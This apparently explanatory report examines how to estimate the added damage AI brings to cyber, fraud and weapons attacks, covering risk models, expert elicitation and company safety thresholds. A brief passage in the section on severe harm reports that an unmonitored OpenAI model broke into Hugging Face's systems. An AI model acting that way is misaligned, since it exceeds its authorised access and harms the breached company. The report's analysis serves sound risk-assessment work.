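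The Cambridge data may also miss beginners in particular, because someone who can get help from AI has less need to ask for it on a forum. If AI enabled people with no connection to the cybercrime world to start attacking computers, they might never appear in the data. The researchers found that newcomers value the company and status a forum offers, not just the information, but they observed only people who had chosen to join one.

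Official figures depend on victims reporting attacks, but many organisations never notice an attack, and others keep quiet to protect their reputation. Those that do report an incident may not know whether the attacker used AI. Investigators may notice noisy AI agents much more often than people who get advice from a chatbot, because the agents are easier to recognise. Publicity can also affect the figures, because organisations that have heard a lot about AI attacks are more likely to look for them.

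AI companies can observe their users in detail, but they can study only the misuse they detect. A careful offender may escape notice, and one who runs an open model on a private computer leaves no records with any AI company. Since the NCSC names cheap open models as one of the main reasons for the rise, the companies' reports probably miss an important part of that rise. Lists of banned accounts also don't show what share of all attackers used AI.

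Commercial interests can affect what companies emphasise. Hughes and colleagues warn that security firms have an incentive to present small experiments as a major development. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) combines the company's November findings with a promotion for its AI security product. Anthropic has mixed incentives, since reports of misuse are embarrassing but also advertise how capable its models are and how well it monitors them. These incentives are a good reason to trust the descriptions of individual cases more than claims about the general trend, though they don't mean the incidents are false.

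The NCSC has no product to sell, and its account of the move to agents supports Google's. But the two accounts may not be fully independent, because companies and governments exchange information about attacks. Anthropic, for example, says it shared intelligence from its cases with the authorities where appropriate.

Even a complete record of AI-assisted attacks would not measure uplift, because it would not show what the same offenders would have done without AI. Prices might provide an indirect check. The Cambridge researchers suggest tracking what people charge for faked sexual images, since a service that gets around a model's safeguards should become cheaper when those safeguards weaken. Similarly, sellers of ready-made attack scripts would probably have to charge less if agents gave beginners a good substitute, although prices could also fall because the scripts had stopped working.

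## Risk models that combine attackers, attempts and damage

To get from uplift to an estimate of harm, researchers can use a risk model, which is a set of estimates and formulas, not an AI system. One of the first for AI-assisted cyberattacks comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. It multiplies four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

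The formula gives severe attacks no extra weight, so a thousand attacks that each cause $1 million in damage count the same as one attack that causes $1 billion.

The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), argues for using numbers because a prediction that risk will rise "significantly" is hard to prove wrong. Numbers also let experts see exactly where they disagree.

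### Nine kinds of attack

Murray and colleagues couldn't model every possible attack, so they chose nine scenarios. They sorted the attackers by a scale from RAND that runs from OC1, for amateurs, to OC5, for the most capable states:

| Level | Typical attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing that redirects a company's payments |
| OC2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing data for extortion; stealing and selling login details |
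| OC3 | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Overloading a company's website; ransomware against small companies; ransomware against large ones |
| OC4 | A leading state-level hacking organisation | Sabotaging a smaller electricity company; sabotaging a large one |
| OC5 | A top-priority unit of a leading state | Spying on a weapons manufacturer |

They favoured attacks that had been common in the past and left out any they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. This is reasonable for estimating how much AI adds to existing crime. But it rules out from the start the possibility that an AI model could let hobbyists attack a power station, which is the kind of risk worst-case testing is meant to find.

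### Damage without AI

For each scenario, the researchers first estimated how much damage attackers would do without significant benefit from AI. They used figures from police, government agencies, security companies and news reports, mostly from the two or three years before attackers widely adopted AI. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each set of estimates.

The published example is ransomware against small companies, in which criminals steal a company's data, lock its files and demand payment. The researchers assumed that ten groups each attack 200 companies a year. An attack has to get through a series of steps, and although the estimated chance of success is at least 50% at every step, the chance of getting through all of them is only 6.4%. A success costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the total is

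10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million per year

Ransom makes up only about a fifth of the damage, because the researchers assumed that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The rest is the cost of recovery, which the attackers don't receive, so the victims' loss is about five times the attackers' income. A risk model counts that loss, whereas the theory of attack cost uses the attacker's profit to predict whether an attack will happen.

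As a check, the researchers calculated that each group would collect about $2.1 million a year, or $210,000 per member before expenses. They considered this plausible for professional criminals.

This baseline improves on most of the human trials because it draws on real attacks, so it includes the help attackers already get from ready-made tools and from services they buy from one another. It reflects what attackers did, though, which isn't necessarily the cheapest existing route. Each scenario also follows a single path, so the model can't show an attacker switching to another method when AI makes that method cheaper.

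### From test scores to estimates

The researchers then used two sets of automated tests to help estimate how the four factors would change if attackers had AI. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers in effect asked the experts how many attackers there would be, or how often they would succeed, if they had an AI model that could solve a particular task.

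For the ransomware scenario, the researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each made 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated everything again. This procedure, called a Delphi study, is meant to let people learn from one another without simply following the most confident speaker.

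It also takes weeks or months, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

Monte Carlo simulation carries the uncertainty in each factor through to the total. A computer picks an expert, draws a random value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible totals. With the best AI of late 2025, the AI-generated estimates for ransomware against small companies put the annual damage between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, leaving out the lowest and highest 5% of results. This roughly 200-fold range reflects how unsure the estimators are about the average year, not how much damage varies from one year to the next.

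### More attacks or more successful ones

Murray and colleagues distinguish two ways in which AI can increase the number of successful attacks. "Efficacy uplift" is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. "Volume uplift" measures the number of attempts:

volume uplift = (attempts per actor with AI × actors with AI) / (attempts per actor at baseline × actors at baseline)

In this invented example, AI brings in more attackers and lets each of them try more often, but does nothing to improve an individual attempt:

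| Invented figures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 20 |
| Total attempts | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 2% |
| Successful attacks | 20 | 60 |
| Damage at $50,000 each | $1 million | $3 million |

Volume uplift is 3 and efficacy uplift is 1. A capability score would not reflect the change. If AI also doubled the chance of success, from 2% to 4%, the damage would be six times the original, because the two effects multiply. The rise in attacks that the NCSC described looks mostly like volume uplift.

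Volume uplift is difficult to estimate in advance. Murray and colleagues' experts had to infer the number of attackers from BountyBench, which tests technical skill. Some objected that skill isn't the hardest part of joining the ransomware business. One well-known gang asked new partners for a one-bitcoin deposit, and victims take a threat more seriously if they recognise the gang's name. Others thought AI could help newcomers work without a gang, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. A higher BountyBench score does little to settle this disagreement.

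### Results for low-skilled and skilled attackers

The model predicted more damage in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of late 2025. Phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional increase. The number of attacks grew most in that scenario and in data theft by very small groups. But the results showed no consistent pattern across the range of attackers, and Murray and colleagues did not conclude that AI generally helps either low-skilled or skilled attackers more.

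The two exceptions were spying by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, where the estimated damage fell. The AI model simulating the experts generated the explanation that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But its ranges also tended to be narrower than those in the baseline. If a baseline range includes a small chance of very high damage, cutting off that part lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same. The predicted falls may therefore come partly from the method.

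None of the four factors was consistently the most important. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the AI estimators expected attackers to worry about getting caught and to run short of equipment. There is reason to doubt this, since the NCSC later described agents that are cheap to run against many targets.

The phishing result would support a focus on cheap attacks, but the evidence for it is weak. The figure is an AI model's estimate of what skill at hacking puzzles implies about writing convincing emails. Neither benchmark tests phishing, and no human experts made estimates for that scenario.

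The researchers also estimated the damage if AI could solve every task in both benchmarks. The estimate was higher than for the AI of late 2025, partly because of attacks that need great skill. For example, the estimators thought the AI of the time couldn't help much with the sophisticated exploits used to sabotage a large electricity company, but that an AI model able to solve every task probably could. AI is now close to solving every task in one of the benchmarks, Cybench. Murray and colleagues used a Cybench score of 55%, while *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of about 93% in July 2026.

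### Attacks on bigger targets

AI might also let attackers who used to choose small victims go after larger, better-defended ones. Murray and colleagues call this "target uplift". They have no formula for it, so they compared the paired scenarios for small and large companies and for small and large electricity suppliers.

For ransomware, the results showed no clear target uplift. The numbers of attackers and successful attacks rose considerably for small companies but only slightly for large ones. For electricity suppliers, the number of attackers targeting large suppliers grew relative to the number targeting small ones, especially with AI that could solve every task. But successful attacks still increased more against small suppliers.

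This method works only if somebody already attacks the larger target. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If nobody does this now, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are zero, so there is nothing to multiply and someone has to make up the number of attackers. Entirely new kinds of attack are even harder to model, and the researchers say these would need a different approach. The model is therefore least useful for the harms that most concern supporters of worst-case testing.

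### Why the size of the baseline matters

Murray and colleagues present their main results as multiples of each scenario's baseline, which makes it easy to see where AI makes the largest proportional difference, but not where it adds the most damage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends absolute figures for this reason, and compares heart attacks with shark attacks to illustrate it. To use invented figures, if heart attacks killed a million people a year and sharks killed 20, a 5% rise in each would mean 50,000 more deaths from heart attacks and one more from shark attacks.

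A small percentage increase in a common crime can add more damage than a large increase in a rare one. Anterola and colleagues use the estimate in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. On that basis, AI would need to increase cybercrime by only 0.2% to add $1 billion in damage, or by 2% to add $10 billion. On a web page about the same research, *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, GovAI asks whether the threshold for action should be a 10% increase, which would add $50 billion. By comparison, a tenfold increase in a rare crime that now costs $10 million a year would add $90 million.

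A small percentage increase in ordinary crime can therefore do more damage than a large increase in something rare. This is probably the strongest argument from risk models for paying attention to cheap attacks.

Absolute figures have the drawback of requiring a known baseline. The 90% confidence interval for the cost of cybercrime runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so a 2% increase could be anywhere from $2 billion to $20 billion. If the baseline were only the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024, the increase would be about $330 million. The figures also depend on how damage is defined. The $500 billion estimate includes spending on security, so it would rise if worried companies bought more protection, even if attacks did no more harm.

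Anterola and colleagues use an absolute measure in their own model. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attacks, the chance of success and the damage, then subtract the baseline. They add up the differences across all types. They calculate that keeping the added damage from a model about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year would require limiting effective access to about 1.5% of full public access. This implies that full public access would add about $67 billion a year, or 13% of the baseline. But the researchers made their own estimates of how much AI changes the attacks, and they describe those estimates as illustrative.

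### Disagreement among the experts

The nine experts in the ransomware study agreed much more about the chance of success than about the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the damage. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the other quantities have no upper limit. Still, estimates are least reliable for the volume of attacks, which capability tests don't measure.

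Some answers were odd. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline, perhaps because the expert hadn't noticed the baseline. Another expert gave the same estimate regardless of the difficulty of the tasks the AI could solve. The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average reported more uncertainty. Some did, but others were confident.

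The AI estimators came within 6% of the human experts on average for probabilities, but their estimates for the other quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts also predicted much larger increases in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. AI produced the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios, so the predicted increases for those eight may well be too low.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) discuss these problems after a workshop with 22 experts. Three of the paper's authors had also worked on the cyberattack model. They point out that asking AI to estimate the risk from AI is circular, and that more capable systems might give biased answers. They also warn that the baseline is becoming harder to observe. As attackers use AI in less obvious ways, fewer recent attacks will show what people can do without it, and researchers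 may have to rely on trials with recruited participants.

A more basic problem is that nobody can check most of the results. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models are meant to predict haven't happened. Researchers can test how much the answer changes when they alter one estimate, which shows where better data would help most but not whether the answer is right.

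### When one rare disaster decides the total

Adding small and severe attacks together makes the lack of data about disasters especially important. Suppose there are 10,000 frauds a year that cost $5,000 each, and also some chance of a single attack that would cost $100 billion. One expert puts that chance at 0.01% a year and another at 1%:

| Invented figures | Chance of 0.01% | Chance of 1% |
|---|---|---|
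| Expected damage from frauds | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected damage from the severe attack | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Severe attack's share of the total | 17% | 95% |

Now suppose an AI model doubles the number of frauds and makes the severe attack a tenth more likely. The extra frauds add $50 million in expected damage. The severe attack adds $1 million according to the first expert and $100 million according to the second. The experts would disagree about which harm is more urgent because they assume different values for a probability that neither can measure.

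Real estimates for disasters are probably no better. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a July 2026 report on whether AI could enable a catastrophic attack on the US power grid. Such an attack would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. Past attacks give very little basis for estimating how likely such an attack is.

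High estimates can dominate the average even within one scenario. For ransomware against small companies, the most likely total with the AI of late 2025 was $103 million, almost the same as the $102 million the researchers calculated without AI. But the highest 5% of simulated totals were at least $1.75 billion each, so they alone add at least $87 million to the average. Someone who looked only at the most likely figure might conclude that AI made no difference, while the average would suggest a large increase.

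The simulation may still underestimate extreme totals. Jackson and colleagues note that most risk models treat the factors as independent, although an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. If several factors rise together, very high totals become more common. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by linking the factors to test scores and drawing all the values in a simulation from the same expert. But they do not model rare, extremely damaging attacks separately, and they acknowledge that people struggle to account for these when estimating an average.

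They suggest that decision-makers might prefer to know the chance that damage will exceed a certain amount. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, regulators of other dangerous industries often do something similar by setting limits for several combinations of likelihood and number of deaths, so that a low rate of small accidents can't compensate for a high risk of a disaster.

For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to calculate a figure. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that this lack of reliable estimates is why researchers have relied on human uplift trials for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Leaving these weapons out of a total because they lack usable data gives the same sum as assuming that AI adds no risk from them.

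For this reason, Jackson and colleagues consider many current models to be lower bounds. They think such models can help compare safeguards, but are less suitable for showing that an AI system is safe enough. But a figure for one scenario can also be too high. Murray and colleagues, for example, assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, without effective safeguards, and that defenders don't improve their methods in response.

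## Why safety policies put severe harm first, and which baseline they use

AI companies must decide whether to release a model before they have reliable estimates of the damage it could do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published safety policies that list dangerous abilities in advance and describe what the company will do if a model has one. All three policies concentrate on severe harm. The companies mostly judge whether a model is dangerous by comparing it with a world without modern AI. When they decide whether to release it, they may also consider the models other companies already offer, a practice some critics strongly object to.

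### What the policies test for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current text took effect in July, has two thresholds for misuse, both about chemical and biological weapons. One covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background produce known kinds of weapon, and the other covers models that could help a well-funded team develop new ones. The policy has no threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks.

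OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of ability in each area it covers. A "High" ability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model that has it. A "Critical" ability creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards while still developing the model.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "critical capability levels" for severe harm from CBRN weapons and from cyberattacks. The April 2026 edition added a lower, "tracked" level for CBRN attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm. That edition was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

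| Threshold | What the model can do | Whom it helps | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help to produce and use them | People with a basic technical background | None stated |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | Replace a scarce specialist | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Recruiting the specialist, with AI no better than in 2023 |
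| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | Give meaningful help with creating a known threat | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical | Enable a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the production work itself | Experts, or no human needed | None stated |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Not specified | None stated |
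| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack | No human needed beyond setting a goal | None stated |
| Google, CBRN | Add expected harm on a severe scale | Attackers with low to medium resources | No generative AI |
| Google, cyber | Add expected harm on a severe scale | Not specified | No generative AI |

None of these thresholds is about complete beginners. OpenAI's "novices" have some technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of the background it has in mind. The Amazon study excluded anyone who had completed a major or minor in the relevant field, so its participants may have been less qualified than the people these thresholds describe. A trial that finds little uplift for such participants doesn't show that a model is below the thresholds.

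Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is unusual because it describes what a team would have to do without the model, which is to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. Recruitment may well be that team's cheapest existing route, but researchers could hardly reproduce it in a control group.

The companies try to find out how much help a determined attacker could get from a model. OpenAI tests at the strongest settings, with the best supporting software available and a version of the model that almost never refuses requests. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people may later find ways to get more out of the model. Anthropic doesn't name specific tests in its policy. It thinks developers should have to make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of a model will make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.

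OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyber (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had rated earlier models High. Eleven days later, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

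### Official rules and the burden of proof

Companies also have to meet legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California law on the most advanced models. It covers the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. This threshold is much lower than the one in the *Preparedness Framework*, where severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it still excludes most ordinary crime. A million separate frauds of $5,000 each would cost victims $5 billion, but each one would fall far below the threshold.

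The baseline in this document changes from one tier to the next. A model is in the lowest tier for CBRN weapons if it gives minimal advantage over public information or search engines, and in the middle tier if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. Public resources now include free AI models, so a new model might add almost nothing to them and still give a novice far more help than anything from 2021. Such a model would seem to fit both tiers. OpenAI doesn't explain which comparison would take priority, though a cautious reader would choose the higher tier.

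In 2024, the U.S. government's AI Safety Institute drafted guidelines on managing the risk that people will misuse AI models. Bommasani, who had helped develop the marginal risk framework, and four colleagues replied in Stanford HAI's *Response to U.S. AI Safety Institute's Request for Comment* (2024). They asked the institute to ensure that developers could keep releasing open models unless there was evidence of marginal risk.

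Asking for evidence of added risk puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a model. OpenAI has sometimes done the opposite, treating a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't show that the model had not. With the evidence available, this choice can decide whether a model is restricted. For example, Active Site's trial found no significant effect of AI on success at the three core laboratory tasks, but could not rule out that AI doubled the success rate. Someone who wants evidence of added risk would see no reason to restrict those models, while someone who wants evidence of safety would add safeguards.

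### The case for severe harm

OpenAI sets a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. A risk has to meet five criteria before the company tracks it closely:

- **Plausible.** There is a believable way for advanced AI to cause the harm.
- **Measurable.** Tests can track the ability that would lead to it.
- **Severe.** The harm could reach the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
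- **Net new.** The attacker could not cause the harm at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and no advanced AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it after the event that causes it.

The last criterion reflects one of the best arguments for worst-case testing, which is that some harms cannot be undone. A bank can refund a fraud victim and a company can restore its files from a backup, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading. Google similarly considers defences against some CBRN threats difficult to build, but expects automated defences and changes in people's behaviour to limit the damage from cyberattacks. If Google is right, the argument from irreversibility is stronger for biology than for hacking.

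Safeguards also take time to build, so a company needs to know about a dangerous ability before attackers start using it. OpenAI begins work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even if it hasn't formally decided that the model has. Google uses "alert thresholds" to detect when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. After a warning about its model Astra, OpenAI tightened security, paused any work on the model that didn't yet meet the new requirements, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent.

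Companies can easily misjudge a model if they don't test for abilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI wasn't monitoring one of its unreleased models when it broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model wasn't monitored because the company had underestimated what it could do.

Past incidents can't settle the matter either, because there is no record of the worst harms. OpenAI accepts that experience with released models is an important source of information about existing risks, but thinks companies may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. Waiting for data on AI-assisted biological attacks would mean waiting until one happens. In the risk models discussed earlier, a single disaster, even an unlikely one, could outweigh many thousands of ordinary crimes.

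*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, expresses less concern about misuse. It suggests that small-scale misuse will probably happen and attract attention before large-scale misuse does, so a company that runs a model on its own computers could withdraw it in time.

This expectation is reasonable for fraud and most hacking, since criminals usually start small and repeat what works. It is weaker for an attacker who works in secret and needs to succeed only once. It also doesn't apply to open models, which developers can't withdraw. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, the warning might arrive slowly. In late November 2026, the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks that it dated to September.

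### What a severe-harm test can miss

Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the levels poses an acceptable risk, because it shouldn't be able to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. But a model could reach none of them and still make romance scams much cheaper to run. The misuse assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, but none specifically on fraud.

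A large increase in ordinary crime could also fall short of the severity limits. Lukosiute and colleagues estimated that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. That cost would have to rise by 40% to add $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" can mean. A model that caused a 20% rise would add $100 billion in damage a year without doing severe harm by OpenAI's definition. OpenAI might still restrict such a model, because its thresholds depend on what a model can do, not on how much damage follows.

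OpenAI's High threshold for cyber comes closest of all the thresholds to covering cheap attacks. OpenAI says it is concerned that AI could automate existing attacks and greatly increase their number, which Murray and colleagues call volume uplift. However, the commentary on the 2025 framework calls this threshold vague and points out that AI might make human attackers vastly more productive before it automates their work. A strict reader could decide that a model that only made attackers more productive was still below High.

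OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, saying it didn't fit the criteria for severe harm. The company said it would handle political manipulation through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* agrees that many of the problems need a response from society, but argues that OpenAI must still do its part. OpenAI does cover manipulation in the document it wrote to meet its legal obligations, where it describes its approach as exploratory and says it expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

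The companies reply that these policies were never meant to cover everything. OpenAI says its other safety measures address many less severe harms, Anthropic refers to its usage policy, and Google to its general AI principles. This division makes some sense. Common crimes leave evidence, so a company can watch what people do with a model and improve its safeguards. For rare disasters, a company has to test the model beforehand, because waiting to learn from a disaster would mean accepting too much harm.

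Critics can reply that the published thresholds in these policies cover only severe harms, so an outsider can't tell how large a rise in fraud would stop a release. Common crimes are also hard to monitor after release, since scam victims rarely know whether AI wrote the messages.

Google's new tracked level partly addresses the focus on severe harm, because it applies to harm below that threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomes the new level and suggests that other companies consider something similar, but criticizes Google for not explaining the difference between significant and severe harm. Another weakness is that Google has a tracked level for CBRN weapons but none for cyberattacks, where a lower threshold would cover many more real crimes.

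Extending such levels to ordinary crime wouldn't require a different baseline. Under OpenAI's "net new" criterion, a harm already counts as new if AI lets attackers cause it at a lower cost or on a larger scale than before. Mass fraud that only AI makes affordable could therefore meet that criterion. The framework excludes ordinary crime mainly because it requires the harm to be severe.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

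A *pre-AI baseline* compares a new model with the tools people had before modern AI, in practice those of 2023 or earlier. A *post-AI baseline* also includes the AI models that are already available. A model only slightly better than its competitors can therefore look dangerous against a pre-AI baseline but harmless against a post-AI one.

The companies' policies use different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT. Google's baseline has no generative AI, and Anthropic's example includes the best AI models of 2023. For biology, these differences may not matter much, because early trials by RAND and OpenAI found no significant benefit from the chatbots of 2023. Those trials were small, though, and nobody has checked whether the same is true of hacking.

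The choice between pre-AI and post-AI baselines matters much more. Suppose 10% of people can complete a harmful task without AI, and companies then release five models, each slightly better than the last:

| Invented figures | Success rate | Gain over the previous release | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | – | – |
| First model | 12% | 2 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
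| Second model | 14% | 2 percentage points | 4 percentage points |
| Third model | 16% | 2 percentage points | 6 percentage points |
| Fourth model | 18% | 2 percentage points | 8 percentage points |
| Fifth model | 20% | 2 percentage points | 10 percentage points |

A rule might forbid releasing any model that adds more than 3 percentage points to the success rate. If each company uses a post-AI baseline, comparing its model with the previous release, all five models pass, even though the success rate has doubled. With a pre-AI baseline, the second model already fails. Releasing the fifth model straight away would break the rule under either baseline, but under the post-AI baseline a company could comply by releasing the other four first.

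People often call this a "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that stays in a pot because the water heats too slowly for it to notice. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* similarly warns that every model can seem safe enough while the total risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers state which baseline they use, share more information about what contributes to the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it gets too high.

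A post-AI baseline also requires a much larger trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 20%, researchers would need about 196 people in each group. To have the same chance of detecting the fifth model's improvement over the fourth, they would need about 6,000 in each group. A company that compared each model only with the previous release would therefore almost always find "no significant uplift", however far the total had risen.

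The pre-AI baseline of 2021 is also hard to recreate, because even people who use no AI during a trial may have learned from AI beforehand. This would probably reduce the measured uplift.

### Should other companies' models count?

All three companies allow some use of a post-AI comparison when they decide what to do about a model. Google reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It also considers how well its own safeguards work and how often people have misused similar models. So a model can reach Google's critical level compared with a world without generative AI, and Google can still release it partly because other models are just as dangerous.

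OpenAI sets stricter conditions for lowering its safeguards in response to a rival. It must rigorously confirm that the rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

That last condition stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards all the way to a rival's level, but it still allows a large reduction. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of harmful requests and a rival's stopped 50% (both figures are invented), OpenAI could drop to 55% and still be more protective than the rival. Much therefore depends on how strictly the company interprets "meaningfully".

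Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It dropped this promise, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It now separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry.

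If Anthropic relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the total risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how this affected its decision. When this argument plays a major role, its board and a separate trust that oversees the company must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. These rules make the argument easier to examine, but they don't limit how much total risk the company may accept.

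Some critics reject marginal risk altogether as a reason for releasing a dangerous model. Their objection is partly moral, since a drunk driver can't excuse endangering other people by pointing out that the road is already full of drunk drivers. They also argue that reasoning from marginal risk makes cooperation less likely, because if every company treats the others' behaviour as fixed, none has a reason to stop, even though all of them might prefer an agreement that they all stop.

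The arithmetic supports part of this objection. Suppose five companies each offer an equally good model, and using any one of them raises an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 20%. If one company withdraws its model, the attacker uses another and still succeeds 20% of the time. The marginal risk of each model is therefore zero, but together the five models add 10 percentage points. Every company could truthfully report that its model made no difference, and a regulator who added up the five reports would wrongly conclude that AI had made no difference.

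The usual defence of marginal risk is that a company can control only its own decisions. In this example, withdrawing one model would protect nobody, and honest users would lose a useful product. Google similarly says that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. On this view, the right response to the five models would be a rule that applied to all five companies.

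Both sides have a point because they are answering different questions. Comparing a model with existing models shows what one company can achieve alone, while comparing it with a world without AI shows what all the companies could achieve together. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and much of the disagreement is about the word "unavoidably". The risk from an open model that people have already copied is close to unavoidable, but the risk from a rival's closed model isn't, because the rival could improve its safeguards and a government could require it to.

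The defence also depends on the other model being a real substitute. A new model may be cheaper or easier to use. Its safeguards may also have different gaps, so that it answers a request other companies' models refuse. A company that claims zero marginal risk should therefore show that attackers could do as well with another model, which none of the published trials was designed to test.

### When AI is already the cheapest route

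The difference between the two baselines used to matter less to people comparing models with the cheapest existing route. When Kapoor and colleagues published their framework in early 2024, that route was usually a search engine, a ready-made tool or another person. For some attacks, it is now another AI model. RAND's agent, for example, solved every challenge in the cyber trial for less than $20 in total.

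If the cheapest existing route already uses AI, comparing a new model with it means using a post-AI baseline, whether or not the tester intended to. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attack costs $1,000 without AI, $100 with a free open model, and $90 with a new model. The new model saves the attacker $10 compared with the cheapest existing route and $910 compared with a world without AI. A tester who reported only the $10 would be right about the new model but would leave out the $900 that earlier AI had already saved the attacker.

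The order of release also matters. By releasing the open model, its developer cut the cost of the attack by $900, and every later developer can argue that its own model adds little because of that release. If attackers can already get the same help for free, restricting later models won't achieve much. The most important decision for this attack is therefore whether to release the first open model that makes it cheap, and nobody can undo that release.

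A closed model is a less reliable baseline. If the $100 option had been a company's online service, that company could later block the attack with better safeguards. The new model, though unchanged, would then save attackers $910 instead of $10. Similarly, in the safe example, raising the price of the bribe made a previously useless method valuable. A release decision based on a rival's weak safeguards can therefore become a mistake as soon as the rival improves them.

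Withholding a closed model can give defenders time to prepare, even when an equally capable open model seems certain to arrive. The AI Security Institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in mid-2026. That could be enough time for companies to fix many of the software flaws the new model would find, but probably not for a government to prepare for a new kind of biological attack. The benefit of waiting depends on what defenders can do in that time, which neither baseline measures.

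The two baselines give nearly the same result for an ability that no existing model has. If no earlier model could help a well-funded team replace a leading weapons specialist, the first model that can will show a large uplift over both the tools of 2023 and last month's best AI. The choice of baseline therefore matters much less for the first test of a new severe ability than for ordinary cybercrime, where attackers already have cheap AI. It becomes just as important for severe harm once a second company builds a model with the same ability and can cite the first as its baseline.
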